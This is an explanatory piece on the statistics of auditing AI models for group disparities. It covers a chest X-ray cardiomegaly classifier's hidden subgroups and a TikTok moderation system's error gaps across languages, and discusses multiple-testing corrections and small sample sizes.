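In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) audited a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They clustered 22,263 validation images by visual features and the model's predictions, which produced 15 groups. They then assigned 22,281 separate test images to these groups and compared each group with all the other images, using a Bonferroni correction.

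Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15 discovered groups, sensitivity in seven and specificity in ten. Among 17 groups defined by recorded facts such as sex, race and camera position, accuracy differed in eight, and the gaps were smaller. In one discovered group, mostly men with a high body mass index, sensitivity was 10%, compared with 47% overall.

Testing on separate images prevents the search from creating false disparities, but some of the results follow from how the clustering works. In the group with the lowest accuracy, 61%, the model calls nearly every image positive, so the group's specificity is close to zero almost by definition, and its accuracy is roughly the share of its images that show an enlarged heart. Many patients in the dataset also have several X-rays, so a test that treats the images as independent overstates the evidence.

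Bissoto and colleagues switched to Benjamini–Hochberg to describe the groups. They tested each group for links with the recorded facts and kept only links above a minimum strength. Benjamini–Hochberg is a looser standard, which makes sense here because a wrong description does less harm than a wrong claim that the model performs poorly for a group of patients. Some groups matched no recorded fact, so doctors would have to examine the images in each of those groups to find out what they have in common.

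In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) audited a published system for moderating TikTok videos. They had 790 test clips: 482 in Vietnamese, 234 in English and 74 whose language the software couldn't identify. They planned to report the largest gap in error rates between any two groups. Testing only the pair with the largest gap would be a small-scale case of choosing a comparison and testing it on the same data, so they tested all three pairs for both false positives and false negatives, using Fisher's exact test with Holm's correction.

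None of the six comparisons was significant, even before the correction. The largest gap in false positive rates was eight percentage points, between the unidentified clips and the English ones. But false positives can occur only among harmless clips, and only 12 of the unidentified clips were harmless. The system wrongly flagged two of those 12 and four of the 46 harmless English clips, which gives a p-value of about 0.59. If it had wrongly flagged four of the 12, the p-value would have been 0.049, which would still not be significant after Holm's correction.

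Subasi and Chudziak then looked at an earlier stage of the system, where they could use every clip. The system keeps only the first 64 word pieces of each video's text, and it splits Vietnamese into more pieces than English. It therefore processes a smaller share of the text from Vietnamese clips, and this difference was significant after Holm's correction. With only 12 harmless clips, they could not tell whether the system's decisions are also unequal.
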